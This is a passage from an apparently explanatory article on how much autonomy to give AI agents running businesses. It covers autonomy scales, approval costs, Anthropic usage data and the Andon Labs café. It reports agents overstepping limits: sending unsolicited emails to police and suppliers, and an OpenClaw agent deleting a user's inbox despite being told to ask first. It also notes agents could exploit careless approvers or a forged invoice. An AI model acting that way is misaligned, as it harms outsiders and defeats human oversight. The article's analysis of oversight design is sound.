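Errors can also repeat across copies of an agent. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent and each places one order, with a 2% chance of error. If the errors are independent, about 20 orders will be bad. If they all come from one misleading product page, all 1,000 orders will be bad 2% of the time and none will be otherwise. The average is the same, but 1,000 returns at once are much harder for the supplier to handle than 20. Each shopkeeper sees only one order, which may look normal, so the supplier or the agent's developer is more likely to notice the pattern.

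Finally, an operator who counts only their own losses will require approval for too few actions. A mistaken email may waste ten minutes of the recipient's time without harming the operator. The operator could add that time to the loss in the formula, but the recipient still never agreed to spend it.

### Experiments on people who didn't sign up

The developer Simon Willison objects to Andon Labs' café for this reason. He finds such experiments interesting but thinks it unethical to let them "steal time from people" who never opted in. His examples are the police officers who received the agent's sketch and the suppliers who received its emergency emails. He considers these messages much worse than the unsolicited thank-you email from the AI Village that infuriated the programmer Rob Pike. He proposes that operators approve any outbound action that affects other people.

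This rule is more practical if it applies only to unusual requests, corrections of the agent's own mistakes, and messages to people who haven't chosen to deal with the business. Taken literally, it would also cover every order, since an order affects the wholesaler, but wholesalers invite orders and can charge for filling them. The café probably sent few enough messages of these three kinds for a person to read them all, and anyone who had asked where the sketch came from could have stopped it.

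Andon Labs argues that businesses run by agents are coming anyway, and that it would rather run them first while monitoring every interaction, according to Observer. If the company is right, mistakes with eggs and napkins at one small café are a way to learn without doing much harm.

The company also doubts that human approval can last. It told the trade site blooloop that people won't be able to stay in the loop as agents take on more, and on its Y Combinator profile it calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Anthropic's test supports this for people who approve dozens of actions an hour, but it provides little evidence about someone who reads three letters addressed to the authorities each week.

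As with the AI Village's emails, monitoring comes too late to help the supplier who receives a mistaken message. Andon Labs could record what its agent tried to send and have a person approve each message before it goes out, which would reveal the same bad decisions. The company would then no longer learn how an uncorrected agent copes with the consequences, but it could study that with suppliers who had agreed to take part.

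Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told executives that agents do better in simpler operations, and that the shop and the café are messier than a vending machine because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators (Fortune). This strengthens Willison's case, since the agents make more mistakes in the businesses that involve the most outsiders.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have proposed scales for how independently an agent acts. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces these scales to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines. It adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each of which describes the role left to the user.

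| Level | The user's role | How the shop's agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directs the work | Compares prices when asked, and the owner places the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Orders stock while the owner negotiates the lease |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans the range and asks the owner which candles to sell |
| 4 | Approver | Runs the shop but asks before any contract or new supplier |
| 5 | Observer | Runs the shop, and the owner can only read the log or switch it off |

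Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if its task is simple and safe. An operator can also choose a different level for each action, such as level 5 for the heating and level 1 for the lease.

One proposed test could help decide which actions an agent should take without approval. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a person gives more help in each new round until it does. This shows the least help the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. That rate should be higher for actions that are hard to undo, but the test doesn't determine how much higher.

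Level 4 may also be less safe than it looks. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged user may approve actions without thinking, and that an agent with bad aims could exploit this. A level 4 agent that needs only one careless click to take a harmful action is almost as risky as a level 5 agent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and oppose the top level, full autonomy. They compared the likely benefits and risks of agents for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. For example, an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop could also empty the account. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control.

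Mitchell and colleagues, however, measure something different from Feng and colleagues. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, because it might then override those limits. Feng and colleagues would put an agent that writes code but needs approval for every command at level 1. They would put an agent that only reorders tins from a fixed menu, with nobody able to intervene, at level 5, although it wouldn't be fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense. An operator could therefore agree with Mitchell and colleagues and still let the agent reorder tins alone.

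They support their position with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The case is a strong argument for human checks before rare and catastrophic actions. It also suggests that a check works when the people doing it have information the faulty system doesn't. A shopkeeper who sees only the agent's own summary of an order has no such information.

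The main argument for full autonomy is that it may bring benefits that supervised systems can't. Mitchell and colleagues cite advocates who hope that very capable AI could compensate for human error or help to solve problems such as hunger. Feng and colleagues add that a person may make the result worse by interfering with work too complex for them to understand. These arguments are weak for a corner shop, where the owner understands the orders.

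### What users and products allow

People let an agent do more without approval as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But they may also have been attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction.

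The company also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these judgements and sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, so 73% is an upper limit. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

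At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to read carefully. The shop's agent would probably take more, because it would write to suppliers and customers all day, while almost half the actions in the sample were software work.

Anthropic uses this evidence to argue against requiring approval for every action, which it says would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later test with planted commands supports that view. Anthropic recommends that people instead watch the agent and intervene, but that can't work for an agent that orders stock at 3 a.m. with nobody watching.

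Products differ widely in what they ask users to approve. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Three agents that work through typed commands asked before sensitive operations such as editing files. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five agents let users watch critical actions live. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needed approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet ran on its own once started.

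Four of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues reviewed had no documented way for a user to stop them, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. The review didn't include testing, so some products may have undocumented controls, and many have probably changed since. An operator should therefore try the stop control before relying on it.

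The researchers rated several browser agents at level 5, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, states that no fully autonomous agent is in operation. Both can be right, because a browser agent may accept no input during a ten-minute task even though a person chose the task and will look at the result.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described losing control of an agent built with OpenClaw, software that people can run on their own computers. She had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting, but it deleted her inbox anyway, and she had to run to the Mac mini it was running on to stop it. Goldman reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks but lost the instruction when it moved to the real one.

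Many careful operators would have made what Yue called a rookie mistake. She tried the agent somewhere safe first and told it to ask for approval. Her approval rule was weak because it existed only as text in the model's context window. A larger inbox may have pushed the rule out, though Goldman doesn't give the cause.

The harness is a better place for such a rule. If it blocks the delete command until the user clicks a button, the agent can't delete anything without approval, even if it forgets the instruction. The operator can also remove the tool, or replace it with one that moves messages to a folder and deletes them after 30 days. Until then, the user can undo a mistake in a few minutes, so the action hardly needs approval.

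Noticing the problem as it happened also wasn't enough for Yue, because the agent deleted messages faster than she could reach the computer. Intervention works only if the person can notice the harm and stop the agent before the harm is done. A stop button on her phone would have saved some messages, and a limit of ten deletions a minute would have saved most of them.

### Reviewing permission when a tool arrives

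An operator may have to reconsider which actions need approval after connecting one new tool. Suppose the shop's agent has a card with a $30 cap, so approval saves only $0.48 an order and the operator no longer requires it. The operator then connects a bank account because a wholesaler wants a transfer. The same model still makes mistakes 2% of the time, but a mistake can now cost $2,000. At the earlier 80% catch rate, approval would save $32 a transfer.

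A new tool can also combine with old ones to let the agent do things the operator never decided to allow. The operator may add a phone line so that the agent can call the wholesaler. If the line also receives text messages, the agent can read one-time codes and complete logins and payments that used to require a person. Similarly, a mailbox is fairly harmless while the agent can only read it, but once the agent also has a bank account, a stranger's forged invoice can lead to a payment.

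Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their proposed autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would confirm the highest level at which an agent operates. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to reapply, though a minor change might get a faster review. A small shop doesn't need such a formal process. Its operator can list what the agent could do by combining the new tool with each of the old ones, then ask the same questions about how much a mistake would cost, whether it could be reversed, whether anyone would notice it, and who would pay.

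It is safest for the operator to approve every use of the new tool at first. If the agent makes no mistakes in 150 uses, the operator can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%, because an agent with a 2% error rate would get through 150 uses without an error only about 5% of the time. This holds only if later uses resemble the ones the operator approved. Yue's weeks of successful trials didn't meet that condition because her real inbox differed from the test one.
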